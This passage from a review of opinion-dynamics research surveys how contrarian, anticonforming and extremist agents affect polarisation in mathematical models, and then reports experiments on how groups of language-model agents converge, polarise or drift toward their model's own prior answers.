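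Agents may also reinforce each other less because they treat agreement as weak evidence. In Martins's extension of CODA, an agent allows for the possibility that its own choice influenced its neighbour's. Suppose an agent that has chosen A expects its neighbour to choose A 90% of the time if A is right and 60% of the time if A is wrong. Agreement then adds only ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 to the agent's log-odds, while disagreement subtracts ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, so one dissenter cancels more than three supporters. The agent's belief in A stops growing when 23% of those it observes disagree, and shrinks when more do. The usual result, that a minority can slow the growth but not reverse it, holds only if agents give agreement and disagreement equal weight.

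Evidence that people reinforce each other in this direct way is thin. The 2022 paper *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* notes that an experiment designed to measure reinforcement through social approval was inconclusive. Whether language models add or average opinions also needs to be measured.

### Why contact with opponents is not enough

Work on another model in which agreement reinforces opinions suggests that bringing the two camps together is not as good as adding contrarians. In *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2019), an opinion can be any positive or negative number, and it fades toward zero unless other agents sustain it. Each contact pushes an agent toward the contact's side, and contacts with stronger opinions push harder, up to a limit. If this influence is strong enough,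 agents who start out moderate become extreme. They form two camps if they mostly talk to like-minded agents, and all end up on one side if they choose their contacts at random.

Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2021), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, made agents in this model more likely to meet people with opposite opinions. The camps did not become moderate at any level of contact they tried, and in many runs the population became more polarised or moved entirely to one side. Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2022), in *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges*, had agents choose some of their contacts at random. When 10,000 agents did this 1% of the time, the two camps merged into a single group with many moderates. Higher rates usually moved everyone to the same side.

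Once the larger side has won over all its opponents, contact no longer exposes anyone to opposing opinions, so nothing counters the reinforcement. *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, a mathematical paper from 2019, shows what can happen then. Its agents give extra weight to opinions that fit their own. If this bias is strong enough and everyone starts on the same side of neutral, they reach a consensus more extreme than any of their initial opinions. Unlike ordinary opponents, contrarians never join the larger side for good, because they change sides when the group does.

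### Mixed ties in Baron's model

Baron (2021), in *Consensus, polarisation and coexistence in a continuous opinion dynamics model*, combined averaging and reinforcement in a single equation for opinions between 0 and 1:

dx_i/dt = g(x_i) [M − x_i + Σ_j z_ij (x_j − ½)]

M is the mean opinion of the population, so the term M − x_i pulls agent i's opinion toward the average. The factor g(x) = x(1 − x) keeps opinions within the scale. The fixed tie z_ij determines how agent i responds to agent j. A positive tie pushes i toward j's side of the midpoint, and a negative (contrarian) tie pushes it toward the other side.

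If everyone is at 0.6, the averaging pull is zero and the ties add up to a push of 0.1μ, where μ is the average tie multiplied by the size of the population. A positive μ moves everyone outward to the extreme, while a negative μ moves them back toward 0.5 with a push that fades as they approach it. Contrarians in the CODA model have no such resting point, because a neighbour at 51% pushes them as hard as one at 99%.

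Baron drew the ties at random. The parameter σ sets how much they vary, and Γ sets how mutual they are. The table shows four of his simulations, all with Γ = 0.5.

| Average tie (μ) | Variation (σ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Most agents at the same extreme |
| −0.15 | 0.6 | A stable spread, mostly moderate |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | Consensus at the centre |
| 0.3 | 2 | Polarisation, with some agents repeatedly changing sides |

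Baron describes the ties behind central consensus as mostly contrarian, but the majority can be slim. In a population of 400, a size he often used, the third row implies that only about 52% of ties are contrarian. Such a small bias can still produce consensus because it adds up over hundreds of ties, while the random differences largely cancel out.

They cancel only if the ties are similar enough. Consensus at the centre requires σ(1 + Γ) to be below 1. If it is above √2, lowering μ far enough leads to polarisation instead. An agent then has strong allies and strong opponents at once, and these can push it the same way: allies on one side draw it toward them, and opponents on the other drive it further off. In the polarised state, the share of agents who are not at an extreme is 1/(σ(1 + Γ))², which is one ninth in the last row. This share doesn't depend on μ, so making ties more contrarian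 on average would no longer moderate anyone. (Baron's random ties do not include an agent that opposes everybody, so the model does not give the effect of a single devil's advocate.)

In both CODA and Baron's model, agreement makes opinions more extreme, and contrarians moderate the group by counteracting this drift. When agents simply average their opinions, there is no such drift, so a contrarian can only pull the others toward its own position.

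## Contrarians in bounded-confidence models

Agents in bounded-confidence models only average opinions, so contrarians have no outward drift to counteract. Martins and Kuba point out that such models can describe how existing extreme opinions spread but not how they first appear. The usual problem in these models is that the population breaks up into separate clusters. Contrarians might reconnect the clusters, but they might also push them further apart or drag one to the end of the scale.

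The outcome depends on the rule that contrarians follow, and modellers have used the word for several rules, as *Contrarian effect in opinion forming* (2021) recounts. A graded scale allows more variety than a choice between two options. An agent that wants to differ from a group at 7 out of 10 could move to 3, to 5 or to 9, and a move to 9 can only make the group more extreme. (The modellers use a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral, so a bound of 0.4 corresponds to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.)

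### Seeking distance from the crowd

Weisbuch wanted to explain how extremism arises in a population that has no committed extremists at the start. He mixed ordinary bounded-confidence agents, whom he calls conformists, with a few anti-conformists. Their rule comes from a 2015 model by Paul Smaldino and Joshua Epstein about people who want to be distinctive. An anti-conformist looks at all the opinions within its bound and moves part of the way toward a target:

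x* = m + δσ

Here m is the mean of those opinions, σ is their standard deviation, and δ sets how distinctive the agent wants to be. Weisbuch made δ positive for anti-conformists with opinions above neutral and negative for those with opinions below it.

Suppose an anti-conformist sees five other agents at 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 on the 0-to-10 scale. Their mean is 6.8 and their standard deviation σ is 0.75, so with δ = 2 the anti-conformist aims for 8.3. A contrarian would oppose the group's leaning, but this agent takes a more extreme position in the same direction, which Weisbuch describes as "more catholic than the Pope". If the five then agree on 6.8, σ falls to zero and the target also becomes 6.8, so the rule keeps an agent away from the group only while the group's members disagree.

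Weisbuch simulated 1,000 agents, initially spread evenly over the scale. Fifty of them were anti-conformists with δ = 2. With a bound of 0.3, conformists on their own should form three clusters, near −0.66, 0 and 0.66. When anti-conformists spoke as often as everyone else, they moved to the edges of the population within a few dozen steps, but the conformists settled about where they would have without them. When each anti-conformist spoke 20 times as often as a conformist, four clusters formed. Two were near the ends of the scale, and the rest of the conformists moved closer to the centre.

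If anti-conformists make up a share r of the population and each speaks f times as often as a conformist, the chance that a conformist's next partner is an anti-conformist is rf/(1 + r(f − 1)). With r = 5%, this chance is 5% when f = 1 and 51% when f = 20. Weisbuch justifies f = 20 by citing the energy of political activists and the media's taste for extreme views, but he did not estimate it from data. In a group of six where everyone speaks equally often, a single dissenter supplies 20% of what each of the others hears, which is between the 5% and 51% in Weisbuch's two cases.

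He then ran 100 simulations for each of several bounds, with f = 20 throughout.

| Bound | Conformists on their own | Share of conformists at each extreme, with anti-conformists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Three clusters | 0.227 |
| 0.4 | Two clusters | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | One cluster at the centre | 0.43 |

The change is most striking at 0.6, where conformists who would have agreed near the centre mostly ended up in two extreme camps. At 0.4, the anti-conformists also made some agents more moderate. Without them, half of the conformists would have settled near −0.5 and half near +0.5. Instead, about a third went to each extreme, averaging 0.91 from neutral, and the rest settled around the centre. The average distance from neutral still rose, from 0.5 to about 0.6. The population's spread, as Starnini and colleagues measure it, rose from 0.5 to 0.74, past their dividing line of 0.58.

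Anti-conformists can pull conformists with a wider bound more easily, because those conformists listen to agents whose opinions are further from their own. At a bound of 0.7, only 6% of conformists were left in the middle. At 0.9, everyone agreed again, but the shared opinion could be almost anywhere on the scale, whereas conformists alone would have agreed near the centre.

The anti-conformists' influence depended heavily on when they spoke. At a bound of 0.4, Weisbuch let f fall steadily from 20 to 1 in one set of simulations and rise from 1 to 20 in another, so the average was the same. The result when the anti-conformists spoke most at the beginning was nearly the same as if they had spoken 20 times as often throughout, but they had almost no effect when they spoke most at the end. By then the conformists had gathered into clusters, and some probably held opinions too far from the anti-conformists'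 to be influenced by them.

Anti-conformists also lost influence if they tried to be too distinctive. At a bound of 0.3, conformists followed them further out as δ increased to about 2.5. Above that value, the anti-conformists moved beyond the outermost conformists, and fewer conformists followed. This threshold was 2.8 for a bound of 0.4 and 3.2 for a bound of 0.6. To have any effect in a bounded-confidence group, a dissenter has to stay close enough to other members' opinions for them to respond, whether it is trying to make the group more extreme or more moderate.

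### Leaving a position because others share it

Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron (2025), in *Depolarizing Power of Anticonformity*, argue that models of polarisation have considered only one form of anticonformity, which they call xenophobia, where agents move away from those who think very differently. In their own model, agents move away from an opinion because too many of those around them share it, and this can bring two hostile groups back together.

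Agents hold one of three opinions, −1, 0 or +1, and are split into two equally large factions, one starting at −1 and the other at +1. At each step, one agent meets a panel of four others, each drawn from the opposite faction with probability β. If the agent is conforming, it adopts an opinion shared by at least three panel members when that opinion differs from its own by 1. It ignores opinions that differ by 2, which is how bounded confidence enters the model. If the agent is anticonforming, it abandons its opinion when at least three panel members share it, moving from −1 or +1 to 0, or from 0 to −1 or +1 at random.

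In the dynamic version of the model, each time an agent meets a panel, it anticonforms with probability p and otherwise conforms. In the static version, a fixed share p of agents always anticonform, like the permanent contrarians in majority-rule models.

Without anticonformity, opinions would never change, because the factions are two steps apart and conforming agents can't be persuaded by the other side, however often they meet. Anticonforming agents create a middle position by leaving their own faction. If β is 0.2, the first such agent has an 82% chance of meeting a panel in which at least three members share its opinion, compared with 31% if panels draw equally on both factions. Anticonformity depends on agreement within a faction, so more contact between the factions initially makes it less common.

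At first, conforming agents who have reached 0 tend to return to their old camp, because its members still fill their panels. The middle attracts others only once panels with at least three neutral members are common. Such panels make up 0.4% of the total when 10% of the population is neutral, and 31% when half of it is. This helps explain why Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron found abrupt transitions, in which a small increase in anticonformity took the population from polarisation to the middle ground.

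They measured the outcome with a polarisation index:

I = ½(1 − |c₋ − c₊|) × [c₊/(c₀ + c₊) + c₋/(c₀ + c₋)]

c₋, c₀ and c₊ are the shares of the population at −1, 0 and +1. The index is 1 when half the population is at each pole, ½ when the three opinions are equally common, and 0 when everybody agrees, even on −1 or +1. A low index therefore shows that the two camps have disappeared, but opinions may still be extreme. Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron report moderate and extreme consensus separately.

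In the dynamic version, enough anticonformity led to a middle-ground consensus, in which neutral was the most common opinion. This consensus was strongest just past the transition. Adding more anticonformity weakened it and moved the population toward equal shares of all three opinions. Contact between the factions could not replace anticonformity, but some contact reduced the amount needed. When anticonformity was moderate, too much contact could split each faction between −1 and +1, and the index then rose. With frequent contact, an agent who has moved to neutral can easily go on to the opposite pole, so faction membership no longer predicts opinion even though opinions are still polarised.

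In the static version, by contrast, when contact was frequent and anticonformists were few, the population agreed on one of the poles, and tiny differences at the start decided which one. More anticonformists led to the middle ground here too. With four-member panels, no faction split internally in this version.

Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron also tested tolerance as a remedy. More tolerant agents moved one step toward a panel if at least three of its members held opinions on the same side of their own, even two steps away. Tolerance ended the polarisation only if the factions had enough contact, whereas anticonformity also worked when they had little. This held for other panel sizes, up to ten members. Like Galam's thresholds, these results assume a very large population and new random groups at every step.

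These simulations start with complete polarisation, and Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron stress that repairing a divided society "is distinct from preventing polarization". Their equations for the dynamic version also show that the same rule, which moderates an extreme consensus, moves some agents to the poles when everyone starts at neutral. If agents always conformed, they would all stay at neutral, but if they anticonform 10% of the time, about 10% of the population is at one pole or the other at any moment. If everyone starts at +1 instead, roughly 10% is at neutral. At 30% anticonformity, both starting points lead to the same result, with about two thirds of the population at neutral and one sixth at each pole.

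Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron cite a 2024 experiment by Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz as evidence that people can behave this way. Participants saw the choices of two other group members and could adjust their own. The prospect of a reward increased anticonformity, even on factual questions, and the estimated frequencies started at 15%, which is of the same order as the level the models need. The experiment is evidence that incentives can produce anticonformity, but not yet that anticonformity depolarises real groups.

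### Moving away from distant opinions

Kurmyshev, Juárez and González-Silva (2011), in *Dynamics of Bounded Confidence Opinion in Heterogeneous Social Networks*, studied agents closer to the xenophobic kind. They mixed concord agents, which always move toward the agents they listen to, with partly antagonistic agents, which move toward some and away from others.

Each agent has an opinion x and a tolerance u, which together define an interval from x − u to x + u. An agent reacts to another only if their intervals overlap. A partly antagonistic agent j that hears agent i updates its opinion by the rule

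x_j' = x_j + μ (h/2u)(h/u − 1)(x_i − x_j)

where h is the length of the overlap, u is the tolerance of agent i, and μ sets the speed. If the two agents are equally tolerant, h is 2u minus the distance between them. Agent j then moves closer if the distance is less than u and moves away if it is between u and 2u. It does not react to anyone further off.

A partly antagonistic agent at 6 on the 0-to-10 scale, with a tolerance of 2, moves up by 0.375μ when its partner is at 7 and down by the same amount when its partner is at 9. A concord agent in its place would use the factor h/u and move up by 1.5μ in both cases. Antagonism is thus fairly weak in this model. The agent joins the majority if most of the group is close to its own opinion, so it does not oppose the majority as such.

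Kurmyshev and colleagues simulated networks of 400 or 1,000 agents and gave each agent a tolerance within 0.2 of a chosen average. A population of concord agents reached consensus whenever the average tolerance was above 0.4. When partly antagonistic agents made up 10% of the population, it still reached consensus at an average of 0.5, but at 0.6 it split into two camps near −0.6 and +0.6. The camps moved closer together as the average increased further and merged at 0.85.

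With only partly antagonistic agents, more tolerance at first increased polarization. Two camps formed at an average tolerance of 0.55 and moved apart as tolerance rose, until they were almost at the ends of the scale. At an average tolerance of 1, they suddenly collapsed into a consensus. The update rule may explain the polarization. Agents with little tolerance ignore distant opinions, while those with somewhat more tolerance notice them and move away. The repulsion stops at a distance of 2u, so camps that repel each other can end up further apart when u is larger.

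These results come from populations that start evenly spread over the whole scale. When partly antagonistic agents all started on the right, between 0 and 1, and tolerance was at least 0.55, most of them settled near 0.5, the middle of their starting range. A small group ended up on the left. Such antagonism therefore produces two large camps mainly when both sides are well represented at the start. It may do little more than create a few dissidents in a group that initially leans one way.

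A mixed population could also change sides. Kurmyshev and colleagues gave half of the agents the antagonistic rule and started between 15% and 42% of the population on the left. The final majority was on the right when average tolerance was just below 0.7 and on the left when it was just above. They call this surprising and do not identify a cause, so the result is stronger evidence that the model is sensitive than that real groups reverse this way.

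### Extremists who hardly move

Extremists with nearly fixed opinions resemble stubborn agents more than contrarians. In *How can extremism prevail?* (2002), Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues put these extremists at both ends of the opinion scale and gave them an uncertainty of only 0.1. The moderates had a larger uncertainty u, which works like a confidence bound. Agents with low uncertainty have more influence in this model, and uncertainty spreads along with opinions, so a moderate who listens to an extremist becomes both more extreme and harder to persuade.

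Deffuant and colleagues illustrated three outcomes with populations of 200 and equal numbers of extremists at both ends. With u = 0.4 and 20% extremists, 96% of the moderates stayed away from the extremes. With u = 1.2 and 25% extremists, 43% of the moderates joined the positive extreme and 56% the negative one. With u = 1.4 and 10% extremists, 98% of the moderates went to the negative extreme. Another run with the same settings but a different random start left all but one of the moderates near the centre.

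To summarise many runs, Deffuant and colleagues squared the share of moderates who ended up at each extreme, added the two squares and averaged the sum over the runs. The sum is 0 if all moderates stay moderate, 0.5 if they split evenly between the extremes and 1 if they all go to the same one. When the average was intermediate, they looked at individual runs, because an average of 0.5 can mean an even split in every run or a mix of half the runs at 0 and half at 1.

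The move to a single extreme began with the moderates gathering near the centre, where they influenced each other and became less uncertain. A simulation stopped at this point would have shown a moderate consensus. But if the cluster was slightly off-centre, the extremists at one end could no longer influence it, while those at the other end still could and occasionally pulled a moderate outward. The other moderates drew that agent back but also moved slightly toward it, so the whole cluster gradually drifted to the extreme.

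Other researchers reprogrammed the model, rarely saw the whole population go to one extreme, and concluded that the original results were wrong. However, their program stopped after 40,000 interactions among 200 agents, before opinions had settled. Deffuant and his co-workers ran the same program for 240,000 interactions and counted opinions beyond 0.7, rather than 0.8, as extreme. The population then went to one extreme in more than 80% of runs for many settings with few extremists and very uncertain moderates.

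The result still depends on how the model represents influence. In a simpler version where every agent kept its initial uncertainty, Deffuant and colleagues found that moderates moved to a single extreme only when u was around 1. When u was above 1.2, they always stayed near the centre because extremists at both ends continued to influence them. In another version, the moderates' uncertainty fell so quickly that the extremists could soon no longer influence them, and no run ended at a single extreme.

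*Comparing Extremism Propagation Patterns in Continuous Opinion Models* (Deffuant, 2006) tested four update rules on three kinds of network. Adding random changes of opinion made little difference, except that some models ended at a single extreme more often. Larger steps had a much greater effect. In a plain bounded-confidence model where everyone could meet everyone else, raising the step size μ from 0.3 to 0.7 always produced two extreme camps if the moderates' uncertainty was above 0.6 and extremists made up more than 4% of the population. In several set-ups, populations of 2,500 agents ended at a single extreme less often than populations of 400, because one agent's movements shift a large cluster less.

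Once the moderates have moved to the positive end, the extremists there agree with them, and the extremists at the negative end are too far away to influence them. A contrarian at the positive end would instead start to argue for the other side, although bounded confidence could still lead the others to ignore the contrarian if its opinion moved too far at once.

### How the rules compare

None of these agents is quite a devil's advocate. The anticonforming agents in Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron's model come closest, because they react to agreement and leave an extreme position when those around them share it. But a devil's advocate facing a moderate group would have to argue for something less moderate. The table includes the contrarians of the CODA model for comparison.

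| Agent | Whom it opposes | Where it moves | How often and when it speaks | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-conformist (Weisbuch) | The crowd within its bound | Further out on its own side | No more often than others, or 20 times as often; early speaking is decisive | Almost none at equal frequency; large extreme camps at 20 times |
| Anticonforming agent (Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron) | Those who share its opinion | From a pole to neutral, or from neutral to a random pole | As often as others, throughout | Can bring polarised factions to the middle; disturbs a moderate consensus |
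| Partly antagonistic agent (Kurmyshev and colleagues) | Those at a medium distance | Away from them, but toward those nearby | As often as others, throughout | A share of 10% can split a consensus into two camps |
| Confident extremist (Deffuant and colleagues) | Nobody by rule; it disagrees with moderates | Hardly at all | As often as others, throughout, but with more influence | Moderates stay central, split between the extremes or all go to one |
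| CODA contrarian (Martins and Kuba) | Whoever it observes | One step toward the opposite choice | As often as others, throughout | Others become certain more slowly |

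## Which way groups of language models drift

Agreement might push groups of language models toward extremes, as it does the agents in the CODA model. The language models might instead average their answers. Or each agent might drift back, whatever the others answer, toward its model prior, the answer the model tends to give alone.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose all the agents in a group start with the same rating on a scale from 0 to 10, so they have nothing to compromise over.

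| | All start at 7 | All start at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Stay at 7 | Stay at 3 |
| Reinforcement | Rise toward 10 | Fall toward 0 |
| Pull toward a prior of 9 | Rise toward 9 | Rise toward 9 |
| Pull toward a prior of 5 | Fall toward 5 | Rise toward 5 |

A prior can sit near the end of the scale or in the middle, so the same pull can make a group more extreme on one question and more moderate on another. If a group moves from 7 to 9, the cause could be reinforcement or a prior of 9. An experimenter can separate the two by also starting a group at 3, or by asking a lone agent the same question repeatedly. The lone agent should still move toward its prior, whereas reinforcement of the CODA kind requires other agents to agree with.

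What a dissenter can do also depends on why the group drifts. If reinforcement causes the drift, dissent interrupts the agreement that drives it. If the drift comes from the prior, the other agents would keep drifting even without agreement. A dissenter could then only offset the drift with its own influence, which would make the group less accurate whenever the prior is right.

### A repeat of the group-polarisation experiment

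Liu and colleagues adapted Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment for language models. They gave four agents starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, had them discuss one question until they agreed, and then asked each for an individual rating. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash or Gemma 4 26B. Since no agent started below neutral, the group's mean was also its average distance from neutral. This avoids the problem Lamm and colleagues found in the human studies, where the mean could become more extreme just because a lone opponent gave in.

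The groups did not polarise. In preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues tried three starting spreads twelve times each, and none produced polarisation. With the widest spread, which they kept for the main experiment, the groups moved 0.58 points toward the centre. In the main experiment, the mean shift over 24 combinations of model and wording was −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the combinations are independent, the 95% interval is about −0.33 to +0.15. The French students of 1969 had shifted outward by 0.28 and 0.48 on a scale of the same length, so an effect of that size would probably have been visible. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final mean was between 1 and 2, as compromise around the starting mean of 1.5 would produce.

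They also tried to produce the effect by adding a sentence to every agent's profile. A sentence that made agents more open to unfamiliar arguments changed the shift by +0.19, and one that told them to speak their minds rather than settle in the middle changed it by +0.09. Neither change was clearly different from zero, although the second sentence raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run. The only clear change came from telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up, which lowered the shift by 0.23.

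Persuasive arguments theory may explain the missing effect. Students bring different reasons to a discussion and can learn new ones from each other, while four copies of one model draw on the same stock of arguments. A profile sentence can make the copies more receptive, but it doesn't give them new arguments. The experimenters also assigned the agents their ratings, whereas the students already held theirs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that discussion alone doesn't polarise these models, but weaker evidence about groups whose members know different things.

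### Looking for repulsion

Disagreement could also make agents more extreme if they moved away from their opponents, as some agents in bounded-confidence models do. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested five models for this and found that their answers moved toward the neighbour's rating instead. An agent with an opinion between 0 and 100 saw a neighbour's rating, which Yang varied, and then answered again. The coupling gain is the slope of the new answer against the neighbour's rating. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a gain of 0.43, so raising the neighbour's rating by 10 points raised its answer by 4.3. The gain was 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. In a further check on DeepSeek and Claude, an impersonal number had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's rating, so agents seem to treat the rating as evidence rather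 than respond to the neighbour as such.

When Yang confronted a strongly opinionated agent with a hostile neighbour, all five models moved toward the neighbour's position or stayed where they were. In networks of two communities, one starting low and the other high, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. It grew slightly, to between 102% and 109%, only when the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias.

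These results rule out distancing in such tasks, but not directional updating, in which agreement rather than opposition pushes agents outward. One test for directional updating is to start groups at different average ratings and plot the final average against the starting one. The slope is 1 if agents simply average their ratings. It is below 1 if they are pulled toward the prior, because groups with different starting points end up closer together. Directional updating would give a slope above 1, because groups on opposite sides of neutral would move apart. Yang tested four models on four debatable claims, about remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The slopes were about 1, and final averages differed from starting ones by at most 1.5 points.

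Results varied more between models when groups exchanged written arguments. In groups of six, Claude and GPT-5.5 nearly reached consensus, with final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen stayed far apart, with spreads between 59 and 76. DeepSeek had responded most to a single neighbour's number, but it hardly moved when five others argued with it. Coupling measured with one number is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a debate. A group can also stay split without drifting outward.

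### What agents do without a discussion

Some of the human studies include a control without discussion. Such controls are rarer in work on language models, and they can reverse the interpretation of a result. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents one-sentence personas and had them discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered six questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. In the control, agents answered the same questions 20 times and could see their own earlier answers, but they neither wrote nor read statements.

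On this scale, the standard deviation equals the measure of spread that Starnini and colleagues use. A value of 0 means consensus, and 0.58 is roughly an even distribution. The groups started at 0.47.

| Model | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
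| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The Claude Opus 5 agents came together during discussion, from 0.47 to 0.16, but they came together just as much without it, so the drop is not evidence that talking had an effect. The GPT-4.1 agents moved apart without discussion and closer together with it. For Claude Sonnet 5, discussion appears to have slowed a convergence that would have happened anyway.

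The same correction applies to the most striking case of radicalisation in the study. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran groups of five committed supporters and five committed opponents, in which the GPT-4.1 supporters moved from an average of +0.67 to +0.91 during the discussion. Although this looks like group polarisation inside a camp, the agents also moved outward without discussion, and moved slightly less with it. The spread of the whole group reached 0.85 without discussion and 0.75 with it. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1, when playing a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, tends to give a stronger answer than the starting value the experimenters chose.

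Some agents running other models gave up their assigned positions, but only after discussion. Without it, every agent from the five models tested kept to its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side at the end, and the spread fell to 0.18, compared with 0.41 without discussion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% kept to their side, and the spread was 0.39 instead of 0.58. The strongest effect of peers in this experiment was to pull committed agents toward each other.

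There is slight evidence of a push toward the extremes. When the researchers fitted standard opinion models to the mixed groups, a rule that pushes agents toward the poles described Claude Sonnet 5 best in all five runs. On a second topic, the four-day working week, the best fit for Claude Sonnet 5 was the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a form of averaging in which each agent keeps some weight on its starting opinion. The best fit for Gemini 3.7 Flash changed to the pole-directed rule on that topic. Because the tendency varied with the topic, it is hard to attribute to agreement itself. Groups that started at neutral had a spread of only about 0.03 after 30 rounds, so no camps formed, though a shift that all the agents made together would not show up in the spread.

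Labelling the agents as members of rival groups raised the spread of the GPT-4.1 agents from 0.47 to 0.58, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe this as outright polarisation. Since the same agents reached 0.60 with no discussion at all, the labels may only have stopped the discussion from bringing them together. (The control removes the writing of statements as well as the reading of them, so it compares having a discussion with not having one, and does not isolate the influence of peers.)

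### Pull toward the model prior

Groups drift most clearly in one direction when their agents start far from the rating their model gives alone. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the Claude groups in Yang's experiment started at an average of about 48 out of 100 and ended 46 points lower, close to the rating of 2 that Claude gave alone. The GPT-5.5 groups also fell by 46 points and the DeepSeek groups by 18, while the Gemini groups stayed at their starting average. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, the Claude groups fell by 28 points and the GPT-5.5 groups by 27.

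These priors lie at the bottom of the scale, where ratings can only be too high, so Yang repeated the test with facts whose correct values are farther from the ends. One was the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is about 71. Qwen groups ended at that value whether they started at 15 or 90, so the slope of their final average against their starting average was 0. The slope was 0.07 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5. It was 1.01 for DeepSeek and Gemini, which means that these groups averaged their starting numbers even when those were badly wrong.

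Yang's formula for the pull shows how a group can amplify it without any reinforcement. In each round, an agent gives weight γ to its peers, weight η to the prior p and the remaining weight to its own starting opinion. A group with a starting mean of m₀ then settles at

m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, with κ = η/(1 − γ)

If η is 0.1 and agents ignore one another, they move a tenth of the way to the prior. With the same η and a γ of 0.8, they move halfway, because each agent also follows peers who have moved toward the prior. In written discussions, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents seemed to hold on to their latest opinion rather than their first. If so, the pull toward the prior accumulates, and a group with η = 0.1 covers about half the distance in seven rounds and 88% in twenty.

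Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated these influences separately. They had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements for five rounds, on a scale from −2 to +2, with every combination of starting opinions. Their equation for an agent's change of opinion in one round is, in simplified form,

Δx_i = α(x_j − x_i) + β(b − x_i) + δ(2 − x_i)

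The α term is the partner's influence, the β term is the pull toward the model's default b, and the δ term is a tendency to agree with any statement. The full version adds an anchoring effect for the agent that speaks second and lets each influence fade over the rounds. For most of the six models, the default had the most influence, followed by the partner. Most of the movement was over after one or two rounds.

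Brockers and colleagues tested whether the default comes from the model by fine-tuning five copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of opinion. The point toward which the agents converged moved accordingly. This is better evidence than a correlation between solo and group answers, because the researchers controlled the prior.

Reinforcement and prior pull predict opposite shifts on some of the eight claims that Nasim and Fay (2026) gave to populations of 30 agents in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*. They assigned the same set of starting attitudes for each claim, with more agents rejecting it than accepting it, and let the agents rewrite their opinions for 33 rounds. If agreement reinforced opinions, the larger, rejecting side should have gained on every claim. Populations did move toward rejecting the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism,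 by 0.15 on a scale from −1 to +1, but they moved toward accepting that vaccination has reduced child mortality, also by 0.15. They moved least on contested claims. The variance of opinions fell on every claim, by 29% to 45%.

The model's default stance was −0.99 on the autism claim, −0.05 on the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, and +0.89 on child mortality. A population that mildly rejects each claim, at −0.4, would therefore become more extreme on the first, more moderate on the second and change sides on the third. On the two vaccine claims, the evidence also supports the model's default. A dissenter that kept such a population near neutral would reduce extremity by making it less accurate. (These runs had no control without discussion, so repeated rewriting could account for part of the drift.)

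Studies of larger networks have similar findings. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that DeGroot's averaging model predicted fairly well how fast agents converge, through the second-largest eigenvalue, but not which opinion they reach. The final opinion depended mainly on the topic and the model's bias, and hardly on the starting opinions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared opinion models on 60 Llama 3.1 agents that discussed vaccines, and found that a bias term was critical for accurate predictions. By one measure, the opinion model that best predicted the distribution of opinions included only bias and attachment to the starting opinion, with no social influence.

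The prior is weaker when agents receive different facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents part of the background to an ethical dispute or a news issue, along with an assigned yes-or-no stance. After three rounds, they compared the majority answer with the one the same model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5), the kind of issue and which agents could read each other's messages. Chance alone would produce some of these matches. If a group that ignored the prior would match it half the time, a 70% match rate is consistent with the prior deciding 40% of issues and chance deciding the rest.

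In discussions of news issues, GPT-4.1 groups in which every agent read what all the others wrote also dropped 68% of the facts that mattered for the judgment, compared with 19% when agents went through three rounds without interacting. Agents that see fewer facts may rely more on the prior, but Wan and colleagues' comparison of final majorities with direct answers does not show this.

### Groups that move away from the solo answer

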